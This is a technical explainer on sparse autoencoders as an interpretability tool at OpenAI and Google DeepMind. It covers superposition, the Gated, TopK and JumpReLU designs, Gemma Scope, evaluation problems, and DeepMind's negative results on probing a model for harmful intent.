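# Interpretability at OpenAI and Google DeepMind: sparse autoencoders, Gemma Scope and the split over their value

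## What sparse autoencoders are, and why both labs worked on them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Engineers design a language model's training process, but the model learns its own procedures during training, and engineers mostly do not know what those procedures are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool for the first step. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a short list of active entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that a person can name each entry.

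OpenAI and Google DeepMind both worked heavily on SAEs in 2024. They started with the same design and much the same hopes, but DeepMind's team deprioritized the method a year later.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. While it processes a token, each layer holds a list of numbers called the activation. Most current language models are transformers, which also have a residual stream, a running activation that every layer reads from and adds to. The obvious way to interpret a layer is to take one neuron (one number in the list) at a time, find the texts that make that number high, and see what they have in common.

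A single neuron in a neural network often responds to inputs that have nothing in common, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

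One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more concepts than its activation has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction (a particular mixture of neurons) and letting the directions overlap. Researchers usually call a concept represented this way a "feature". A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction partly aligns with it looks slightly active too. This does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most tokens, because two overlapping features will then seldom be active together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that rare features are therefore the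 natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, all five fitted, as the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the two directions farther away. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes the −0.81s, but the 0.31s remain as noise unless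 a threshold filters them out.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks. Nor is superposition the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training pushes towards the lower loss, so the neuron ends up with two meanings even though nothing overlaps. After this and some failed experiments, the Anthropic researchers gave up on training language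 models with readable neurons and turned to decomposing the activations of ordinary models. (OpenAI would later return to changing the model itself, by another route.)

### The basic design

If each activation really is a sum of a few feature directions, then one might recover those directions by looking for a set from which a few at a time suffice to rebuild any activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes this argument, and notes that mathematicians already knew the problem as sparse dictionary learning. An SAE is a cheap way to attempt it. Both labs took their baseline version from Bricken and colleagues. It has an encoder and a decoder:

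$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is an activation of n numbers from the language model. The SAE has M latents, the entries in its dictionary, and M (the SAE's width) is usually many times larger than n. The matrix W_enc has one row per latent, and multiplying x by that row measures how strongly x points in the direction that the latent looks for. The offsets b_enc set how strong the match must be before the latent switches on, and the ReLU sets everything below that point to zero. So f(x) is a list of M latent activations, none of them negative and, after training, nearly all of them zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per latent, and each column is a direction in the language model's activation space. The decoder adds up the columns of the active latents, each multiplied by its entry in f(x),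 and then adds a constant vector b_dec. The result, x̂, is the reconstruction. (The labs' papers subtract a constant from x before encoding, which comes to the same thing as a different choice of b_enc.)

Training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latent activations multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses; a larger λ gives a sparser SAE. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and this kind of training needs a slope to follow, so they use the sum instead. The columns of W_dec must also keep a fixed length of 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f(x) and stretching the columns to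 match, without making the SAE any sparser.

SAEs are trained without labels. A person or another language model later reads the texts on which a latent is active and proposes a name for it. Bricken and colleagues trained one SAE with 4,096 latents on a layer of 512 neurons and found a latent that responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, which suggests that the latent reflects something the model uses and not just a pattern in the text. When they searched the neurons for the same concept, they found only one with any Arabic among its top twenty examples, and only one of those examples contained Arabic. They picked this latent because it was easy to check, so it shows what an SAE can find but is weak evidence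 about the typical latent.

Finding the sparsest set of features that accounts for a compressed vector is NP-hard to do exactly, and there are better ways to approximate it than a one-layer encoder. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker method partly on purpose. A stronger algorithm might find structure that the language model could never access, because the model's own layers are about as simple as the encoder.

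### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect. It acts on the size of every latent activation, when its purpose is only to limit how many there are, and so it pulls the active ones below their proper values. Researchers call this shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a DeepMind paper, illustrate it with the smallest case there is. Take an SAE with one latent, a decoder column of length 1 and no offsets, so that the reconstruction is simply f. Let the true value be 1 and let λ = 1. The loss is then

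$$(1 - f)^2 + f = f^2 - f + 1$$

The slope of this curve is 2f − 1, which is zero at f = 1/2. The loss there is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The right answer, f = 1, has no reconstruction error but a penalty of 1, so its loss is 1. Training therefore settles on f = 1/2, and the latent gives half the true strength.

For a feature with true strength g and any λ, the same working gives f = g − λ/2. Every feature loses the same amount, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength, and any feature weaker than λ/2 disappears. *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs*, a post, derives this result and measures the effect in Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. Scaling each latent back up after training repaired only about 16% of the harm that the SAEs did to the model's predictions.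 The designs that the two labs published in 2024 (Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs) were appealing partly because they avoid shrinkage.

### How researchers score an SAE

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. To measure reconstruction fidelity, researchers replace the activation at one layer of the language model with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much the model's next-token prediction loss increases. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

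Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) reports results for an SAE on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. The SAE had 131,072 latents and an L0 of about 60. Replacing the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, whereas replacing it with zeros raised the loss above 10. Papers often report the share of that larger increase that the SAE avoids, called "loss recovered", which was about 97.5% here.

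That percentage makes the reconstruction look better than it is, because substituting zeros damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI's main paper on the subject, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on the same measure, but with the reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Gao and colleagues preferred this second way of stating the result, which is much more informative.

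A researcher can always improve one score by changing λ, but the other gets worse, so a fair comparison has to include both. Even an SAE that did well on both could be useless. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own latent. Such an SAE would explain nothing, even though it would reconstruct perfectly with one latent active at a time.

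SAEs are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the latents against. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature without settling on one, and worked tentatively with "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron". Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. DeepMind's team tried two kinds of artificial model in which the right answer is known, but one was hard to build in a suitable form and the other was too simple to stand in for a language model. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of the same team, still gave the lack of ground truth as the reason it was so unclear how well SAEs work.

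Linear probes are an older tool whose results can be checked against labelled examples. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from such examples to detect one property, such as harmful intent in a user's request, from the full activation. Someone has to choose the property and collect the examples beforehand, whereas an SAE might find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

### The two teams in spring 2024

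OpenAI's SAE work came from the interpretability group within Superalignment, the team OpenAI had set up to study how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led Superalignment, and both co-wrote the paper by Gao and colleagues. They left OpenAI in the month before it appeared on 6 June 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (2024). In the acknowledgements, Gao and colleagues thank David Farhi, another colleague, for supporting the work after Sutskever and Leike left.

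At DeepMind, the mechanistic interpretability team led by Neel Nanda did this work, as part of the company's main group on existential risk from AI. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) lists interpretability as one of that group's three big bets of the previous year and a half. In April 2024 the team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do further basic science on them.

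In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI said it hoped SAEs would soon help monitor and steer language models, and that interpretability might one day give strong assurances about how powerful systems will behave. It also acknowledged that many latents followed no clear pattern and that it had no good way to check an interpretation. It said a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of latents. Even then, an SAE covers only one point in the model and does not show how the model computes its features or what it does with them afterwards.

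One of the OpenAI researchers described a more modest benefit in the Alignment Forum thread on *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The researcher thought GPT-4 was probably not doing anything dangerous internally, so studying its internals would be useful mostly for learning why current safety training works. If today's models turned out to be simple inside and a later system did not, that would be a warning that the same training might fail on the later system.

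Nanda had greater ambitions for the field. In a talk that July, *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), he said the field's core hypothesis was that models learn algorithms a person could understand, though nothing in training makes those algorithms legible. He compared the researcher's job to working out how a compiled program works. He had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, according to the summary of his 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. The corresponding hope for SAEs was that their latents would be the model's own canonical set of concepts.

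The team was more guarded in its April update. It was unsure whether SAE research would help with AI safety at all, and wrote that mechanistic interpretability was not yet much use for practical work on models. Partly for that reason, the team tried using SAEs for steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change what a model writes. In GPT-2 XL they found a latent for anger. Adding its direction produced angry text more often than an earlier steering vector did, for the same damage to the model's general predictions. The team took this as a sign that SAEs find variables the model really uses. A second attempt, with a vector that makes the model talk about weddings, went less well. The latents that looked relevant to a human made a clearly worse steering vector than the original, and some of the latents that mattered most came from the sentence about *not* talking about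 weddings.

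## Reconstruction tests: Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, and Gemma Scope

In the basic SAE, a latent's activation determines both whether its direction enters the reconstruction, which happens when the activation is above zero, and how much of that direction is added. The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many latents are active, but it also causes shrinkage by reducing the activations of those that remain active. Between April and July 2024, the two labs published three designs that separate these two roles, and judged them mainly by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0.

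### Gated SAEs

DeepMind's Gated SAE came first, in April. Its encoder has a gate path, which switches each latent on or off, and a magnitude path, which sets how strongly the latent counts if it is on:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}[W_{\text{gate}}\,x + b_{\text{gate}} > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{mag}}\,x + b_{\text{mag}})$$

The bracketed term is 1 for each latent whose gate score is positive and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Two separate matrices would make the SAE about 50% bigger, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues made each row of W_mag a rescaled copy of the corresponding row of W_gate. Both paths therefore use the same direction for each latent and differ only in scale and offset. A version with separate matrices performed slightly worse.

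The gate is a step function, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The team therefore applied the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's score, not to its on/off output. They also added a loss term that trains the gate scores to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. Because the copy is frozen, this term cannot distort the dictionary. Each training step takes about 50% more compute as a result, so the team gave the ordinary SAEs in the comparison 50% more latents.

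At many of the sites tested, the Gated SAE needed only about half as many active latents as an ordinary SAE to reach the same loss recovered. It also eliminated shrinkage. Raters who did not know which design each latent came from judged 342 latents from two language models and found the Gated ones at least about as readable as the ordinary ones.

Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of the Gated SAE's gain. In a small one-layer model, the team froze an ordinary SAE's directions and retrained only the scale and offset of its magnitudes. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated SAE, which suggests that the L1 penalty had also made the directions worse.

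### TopK SAEs and the GPT-4 run

OpenAI's TopK SAE, published in June, computes every latent's value, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Its loss is just the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed this kind of autoencoder in 2013. A researcher who wants an L0 of 32 can simply set k to 32, whereas an L1 penalty would require trying several values of λ.

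On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations about as accurately as a Gated SAE at the same L0, and did less damage to the model's predictions. They also tested for shrinkage by keeping the set of active latents fixed and searching for values that improved the reconstruction. The improved values were higher on average for ReLU SAEs, as expected from shrinkage, but showed no such bias for TopK SAEs. As in DeepMind's result, correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the designs.

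Large SAEs have another problem. A latent that is never among the k largest has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no training signal and stays useless. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests, and Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million latents of which only 12 million were alive. OpenAI used two remedies:

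- At the start of training, each latent's encoder row points in the same direction as its decoder column.
- An auxiliary loss, called AuxK, gives dead latents something to do. The SAE first computes its error, e = x − x̂. It then takes the dead latents with the highest values (typically 512 of them) and uses them to build an estimate ê of that error. Training adds ‖e − ê‖², multiplied by about 1/32, to the main loss.

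AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss, and adds only about 10% to the compute required. With both remedies, 7% of the latents in OpenAI's largest SAE were dead.

Having made large SAEs trainable, Gao and colleagues could measure how the error falls as they grow. They fitted this law to SAEs trained on GPT-4, with n latents of which k are active:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

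L is the squared reconstruction error, scaled so that always guessing the average activation would score 1. The first term falls as the SAE gets wider, by about 11% for each doubling of n at k = 32. The second term does not depend on n and is about 0.20 at k = 32. If the fit holds at larger widths, no TopK SAE with 32 active latents could account for more than about four fifths of the variation in GPT-4's activations. Raising k to 128 lowers this floor only to about 0.18. Gao and colleagues were not sure why this floor exists. The activations might contain noise, or structure that is not a sparse sum of directions. They also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error.

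In its biggest run, OpenAI trained a 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken from five sixths of the way through the model. When the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations, GPT-4 performs only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. OpenAI took this to mean that the SAE does not capture all of the model's behaviour. Part of the shortfall may come from the training, because OpenAI lacked the compute to train the SAE until it stopped improving and used passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

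An SAE can reconstruct activations faithfully using latents that nobody understands, so Gao and colleagues tried to measure how much of the reconstruction a person could explain. For GPT-2 small, a program described each latent as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. They then replaced the real latent values with values predicted from these patterns and ran the model. The best SAE still did better than a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, but the substitution lost most of what the SAE had reconstructed. Such patterns are very crude explanations, and richer ones would presumably recover more.

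TopK also gives every token exactly k latents, whether the token is a comma or a highly informative word. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal. In the June version of their paper, they replaced the TopK rule in trained SAEs with a fixed threshold, so that the number of active latents could vary between tokens. The threshold worked as well as TopK when the average number of active latents was below the k used in training, but worse when it was above. DeepMind's next design used thresholds from the start.

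### JumpReLU SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced the JumpReLU SAE in July. Let z be a latent's pre-activation, which is its value before the encoder's final step. The new step is

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each latent has its own threshold θ, which it learns in training.

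Suppose the threshold θ is 0.5 and a latent has a pre-activation of 0.9 on a token where its feature is present, and 0.3 on another token only because of interference from an overlapping feature. JumpReLU outputs 0.9 and 0, while an ordinary ReLU would output 0.9 and 0.3. Lowering the encoder's offset by 0.5 would remove the interference, but the ReLU would then output 0.4 instead of 0.9, and the SAE would underestimate the real feature. If two latents have pre-activations of 0.7 and 0.9 on the same token, JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps both, while TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 0.9.

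A Gated SAE with shared weights computes the same function. Its two paths measure the same direction, so its gate opens exactly when the magnitude path's value passes a certain level, and that level acts as θ. What is new in the JumpReLU SAE is the training, which penalises the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

θ cannot be trained with ordinary gradients from this loss, because the loss's slope with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere. If a pre-activation is 0.9 and θ moves from 0.50 to 0.51, the latent still outputs 0.9 and still counts as one active latent, so the loss does not change. It stays the same until θ passes 0.9, and then it jumps.

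The average loss over all activations does change smoothly, however. Moving θ from 0.50 to 0.51 switches the latent off on every token where its pre-activation lies between those values. Each switch saves λ and usually makes the reconstruction worse. The slope of the expected loss is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I \mid z = \theta] - \lambda\big)\,p(\theta)$$

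Here I is the rise in reconstruction error when a latent at its threshold switches off, and p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at that point. Training stops moving θ when the average I equals λ, so that a borderline activation reduces reconstruction error, on average, by as much as it adds to the sparsity penalty.

Hardly any pre-activation in a batch will equal θ exactly, so the team estimated this slope from those that fall within a narrow window of width ε around it. For a batch of N examples, the estimate is

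$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{|z-\theta|<\varepsilon/2}(I - \lambda)$$

With θ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, a pre-activation of 0.505 would count towards the sum, but pre-activations of 0.3 and 0.9 would not. Narrowing the window makes the estimate noisier because fewer examples fall inside it, while widening it biases the estimate by including examples that are not close to the threshold. The team chose ε = 0.001, after rescaling the activations to a standard size.

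They get this estimate with a straight-through estimator. The SAE uses the real jump to compute its output, but when computing gradients it replaces the jump's slope with an artificial one, which is zero outside the window and a fixed value inside it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that averaging the resulting gradients over a batch gives exactly the sum above. The L0 penalty affects only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights train only on reconstruction, so nothing pushes the latent activations down and there is no shrinkage.

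### The head-to-head on Gemma 2 9B

The DeepMind team trained SAEs of all three types, each with about 131,000 latents, on activations after layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They varied the sparsity and measured how much each SAE increased the model's prediction loss. At a given L0, JumpReLU was consistently more faithful than Gated, and equal to or slightly better than TopK. It also takes less compute to train, since it needs neither TopK's partial sorting nor the Gated SAE's extra loss term. The team called JumpReLU a "mild improvement".

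Five human raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs and gave similar ratings to all three designs. In an automated test, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. The differences between designs were again small. This test was fairly easy, because Gemini made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations.

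One clear disadvantage of JumpReLU and TopK SAEs was that they produced more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These very frequent latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up at most 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 79 of 131,000 latents. If 79 latents were each active on at least a tenth of tokens, they would supply about 8 or more of the active latents on an average token. These SAEs had fewer than 100 active latents per token, so in the worst case a noticeable share of the latents active on a token could be hard to interpret.

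Each lab's own design matched or beat the alternatives in that lab's tests, and DeepMind's full comparison covered one model. I would not rely on the small difference between TopK and JumpReLU, but the advantage of both over the original ReLU design is well supported. *AbsTopK* (2025) offers a mathematical reason for that advantage, which is that JumpReLU and TopK both correspond to penalising the number of active latents, while ReLU corresponds to penalising the size of their activations.

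Later practice has combined TopK and JumpReLU. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token. After training, researchers convert it into a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes JumpReLU and TopK among the standard designs.

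### Gemma Scope

DeepMind used JumpReLU for a much larger project, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Released in August 2024, it includes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for three layers of the 27B model. In the two smaller models, the SAEs cover three sites per layer: the output of the attention step, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP step, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream. Widths range from about 16,000 latents to about a million. The release contains more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels. Together they have over 30 million latents, though many probably overlap.

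Training took more than 20% of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes), because storing them was at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the language models for each new SAE. They thought covering every layer was worthwhile because circuit analysis, which traces a behaviour through a model, needs latents at each step.

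Most of the SAEs were trained on base models, which predict text but have not been trained as assistants. When the team applied these SAEs to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the prediction loss rose only slightly more than it did with SAEs trained on the chat version itself. This matters for safety work, which is mostly about models that people talk to.

Anyone may download and adapt the Gemma Scope SAEs under a Creative Commons licence, and the Gemma models are open too, so an outside researcher can run a model, read its latents, switch one off and see what changes. OpenAI could not offer this for GPT-4 because the model's weights are secret. It released its code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a website that shows passages on which the GPT-4 latents are active. Readers can use these passages to guess what a latent means, but they cannot test the guess by intervening in the model. OpenAI's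 work on GPT-4 also covered only one layer, while outsiders could examine DeepMind's smaller and less capable models from end to end. When DeepMind built a successor for its Gemma 3 models, it kept JumpReLU and added a penalty to prevent latents from activating very often, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

### Good scores without the right features

Reconstruction error gives clear and stable results as a measure of an SAE's quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared it with the measures in SAEBench, a widely used test suite, and found that none of them separated one SAE from another as cleanly. Two of the SAEBench measures gave SAEs worse scores the longer they trained. But reconstruction error can miss qualities that researchers care about. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, are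 much better at keeping different concepts apart, even though they reconstruct slightly less well.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well also recover the true features. It used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs tested explained about 71% of the variance. But JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK 43%, almost all of them the most common ones. TopK and JumpReLU had nearly tied on Gemma 2 9B, and here they reconstructed equally well even though TopK recovered about five times as many features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose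 than these.

Another check is to train SAEs on a language model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained TopK SAEs on both the random and the original models. A language model then wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent.

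In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, both on this test and on reconstruction. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave each token a fresh random input every time it appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. This showed that the test did not simply give high scores to everything. DeepMind's own automated test had included a random baseline, an untrained SAE on a trained language model, which scored markedly worse. That comparison could show that training the SAE matters, but not that the latents reflect anything the language model has learned.

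A likely explanation is that text itself is sparse. Any given word is absent from most passages, and random layers may preserve enough of this pattern for an SAE to find it. A latent that responds to one word is easy to explain and helps with reconstruction, whether or not the model computes anything interesting from that word.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between SAEs on trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Latents in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. The standard scores did not reflect this difference.

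## Tests on a practical task: why DeepMind stopped giving SAEs priority

By early 2025, SAEs reconstructed activations better than the first versions had, but it was unclear whether they were also more useful. DeepMind's interpretability team tested them on a downstream task, one that people can define and score without mentioning interpretability. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help detect deception or debug strange behaviour, they should already make something new possible. Smith and colleagues published the results on 26 March 2025 in the post *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

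### Detecting harmful intent

The task was to tell whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful, regardless of how the model responds. A harmful request still counts as harmful if the user adds a jailbreak (text meant to get past a model's refusals) and the model complies.

The team chose this task partly because they thought SAEs might have an advantage on it. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn noise that is specific to those examples. It can also learn spurious correlations, which hold in one source of data but not in others, or the true signal, which holds everywhere. A dense probe uses the whole activation, so it can easily learn spurious correlations. A k-sparse probe uses at most k SAE latents. If the latents stood for concepts such as danger or violence, a few of them might capture harmful intent without the spurious correlations. The team therefore expected the dense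 probe to do at least as well on familiar data, but thought the sparse probe might do better out of distribution, on data from other sources.

For training, the team took harmful prompts from the public dataset HarmBench and harmless ones from another, Alpaca. They added jailbreaks to harmful prompts and also made harmless prompts that contained harmful text, for example by asking how many words the text had. This gave 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. They tested the probes out of distribution on another 3,850 examples from different datasets, including one of innocent requests that models often refuse by mistake. These examples included jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were not in the training data.

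The probes used activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The team worried that the original Gemma Scope SAEs might have missed concepts specific to conversation, because their training text included no chat responses written by the model. They therefore tried training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones on it. Both helped about equally, so they used the fine-tuned SAEs for most of the results.

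They scored each probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, although the best single latent came close in some cases.

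The k-sparse probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse out of distribution, while the dense probe generalised well. The team had predicted the opposite for good SAEs. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that a probe needs about 20 latents to fit the training set and is "distinctly worse" out of distribution, but in the body of the post they report that five latents close most of the gap and that generally only a small one remains.

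The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation. This probe could use everything the SAE had kept, so any drop in its score came from information the SAE had lost. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, AUROC fell by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 out of distribution. Out of distribution, the probe therefore ranked about one pair of prompts in 20 the wrong way round, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activation. Fine-tuning the SAE reduced the out-of-distribution drop only to 0.039.

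### Why the sparse probes may have lost

Noise cannot explain the result, because both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new examples from the training sources. The sparse probes must have relied more on spurious correlations, or less on the true signal. Smith and colleagues suggest four possible reasons:

- Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not reduce to a few simpler concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then have no short list of latents that captures it.
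- The concepts may be simple, but the SAE may have learned them in a blurred form.
- The SAE may lack some of the necessary directions, so that the probe has to approximate them with others.
- The SAE may represent the spurious cues just as well as the real ones, in which case a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

The team guessed that several of these explanations were correct. If concepts were blurred or missing, better SAEs would be needed, whereas the first explanation might mean that the method has a fundamental problem. It might instead mean only that "harmful" depends on the labellers' judgement, but then it would be surprising that the linear probe generalised so well.

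One reader of the post argued that a probe trained directly on the benchmark labels would outperform an SAE latent even if the latent captured a concept that the model really uses and that correlates 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it. The latent would still be more useful for understanding how the model works. The reader thought it would be stronger evidence against SAEs if they failed to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it was about to refuse.

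If the fourth explanation is right, an easy remedy would be to inspect the latents and discard the irrelevant ones. The team had in effect already done this to the data. In an early run, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team found other formatting differences too, and removed them before the final experiment.

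This cleaning also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same cues and generalised worse, so the final scores understate what SAEs contributed. Smith and colleagues were not sure they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, without reading through the data by hand, but thought that other methods could probably have found such problems given more time.

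### The same question on 113 datasets

One task is a narrow basis for judging a method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Their evidence was not fully independent, because although both lead researchers were at MIT, Nanda was the senior author and Rajamanoharan, from the same DeepMind team, also took part.

They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. Most of the experiments again used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs, and the researchers repeated the main ones on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. To build an SAE probe, they gave each latent i a score

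$$d_i = \left|\,\overline{f_i}^{\,\text{yes}} - \overline{f_i}^{\,\text{no}}\,\right|$$

which is the difference between its average activation on the "yes" examples and on the "no" examples. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the highest scores and trained a classifier on those. Its competitors were five standard methods that read the full activation, including logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) and a small neural network.

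With so many methods and datasets, SAE probes were bound to come first on some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on the test set. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the average test score.

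With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Nobody had expected SAEs to win under those conditions, because they lose some information and a dense probe has enough examples to learn from. The researchers then made the tasks harder. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. (For flipped labels, the validation data were unreliable too, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

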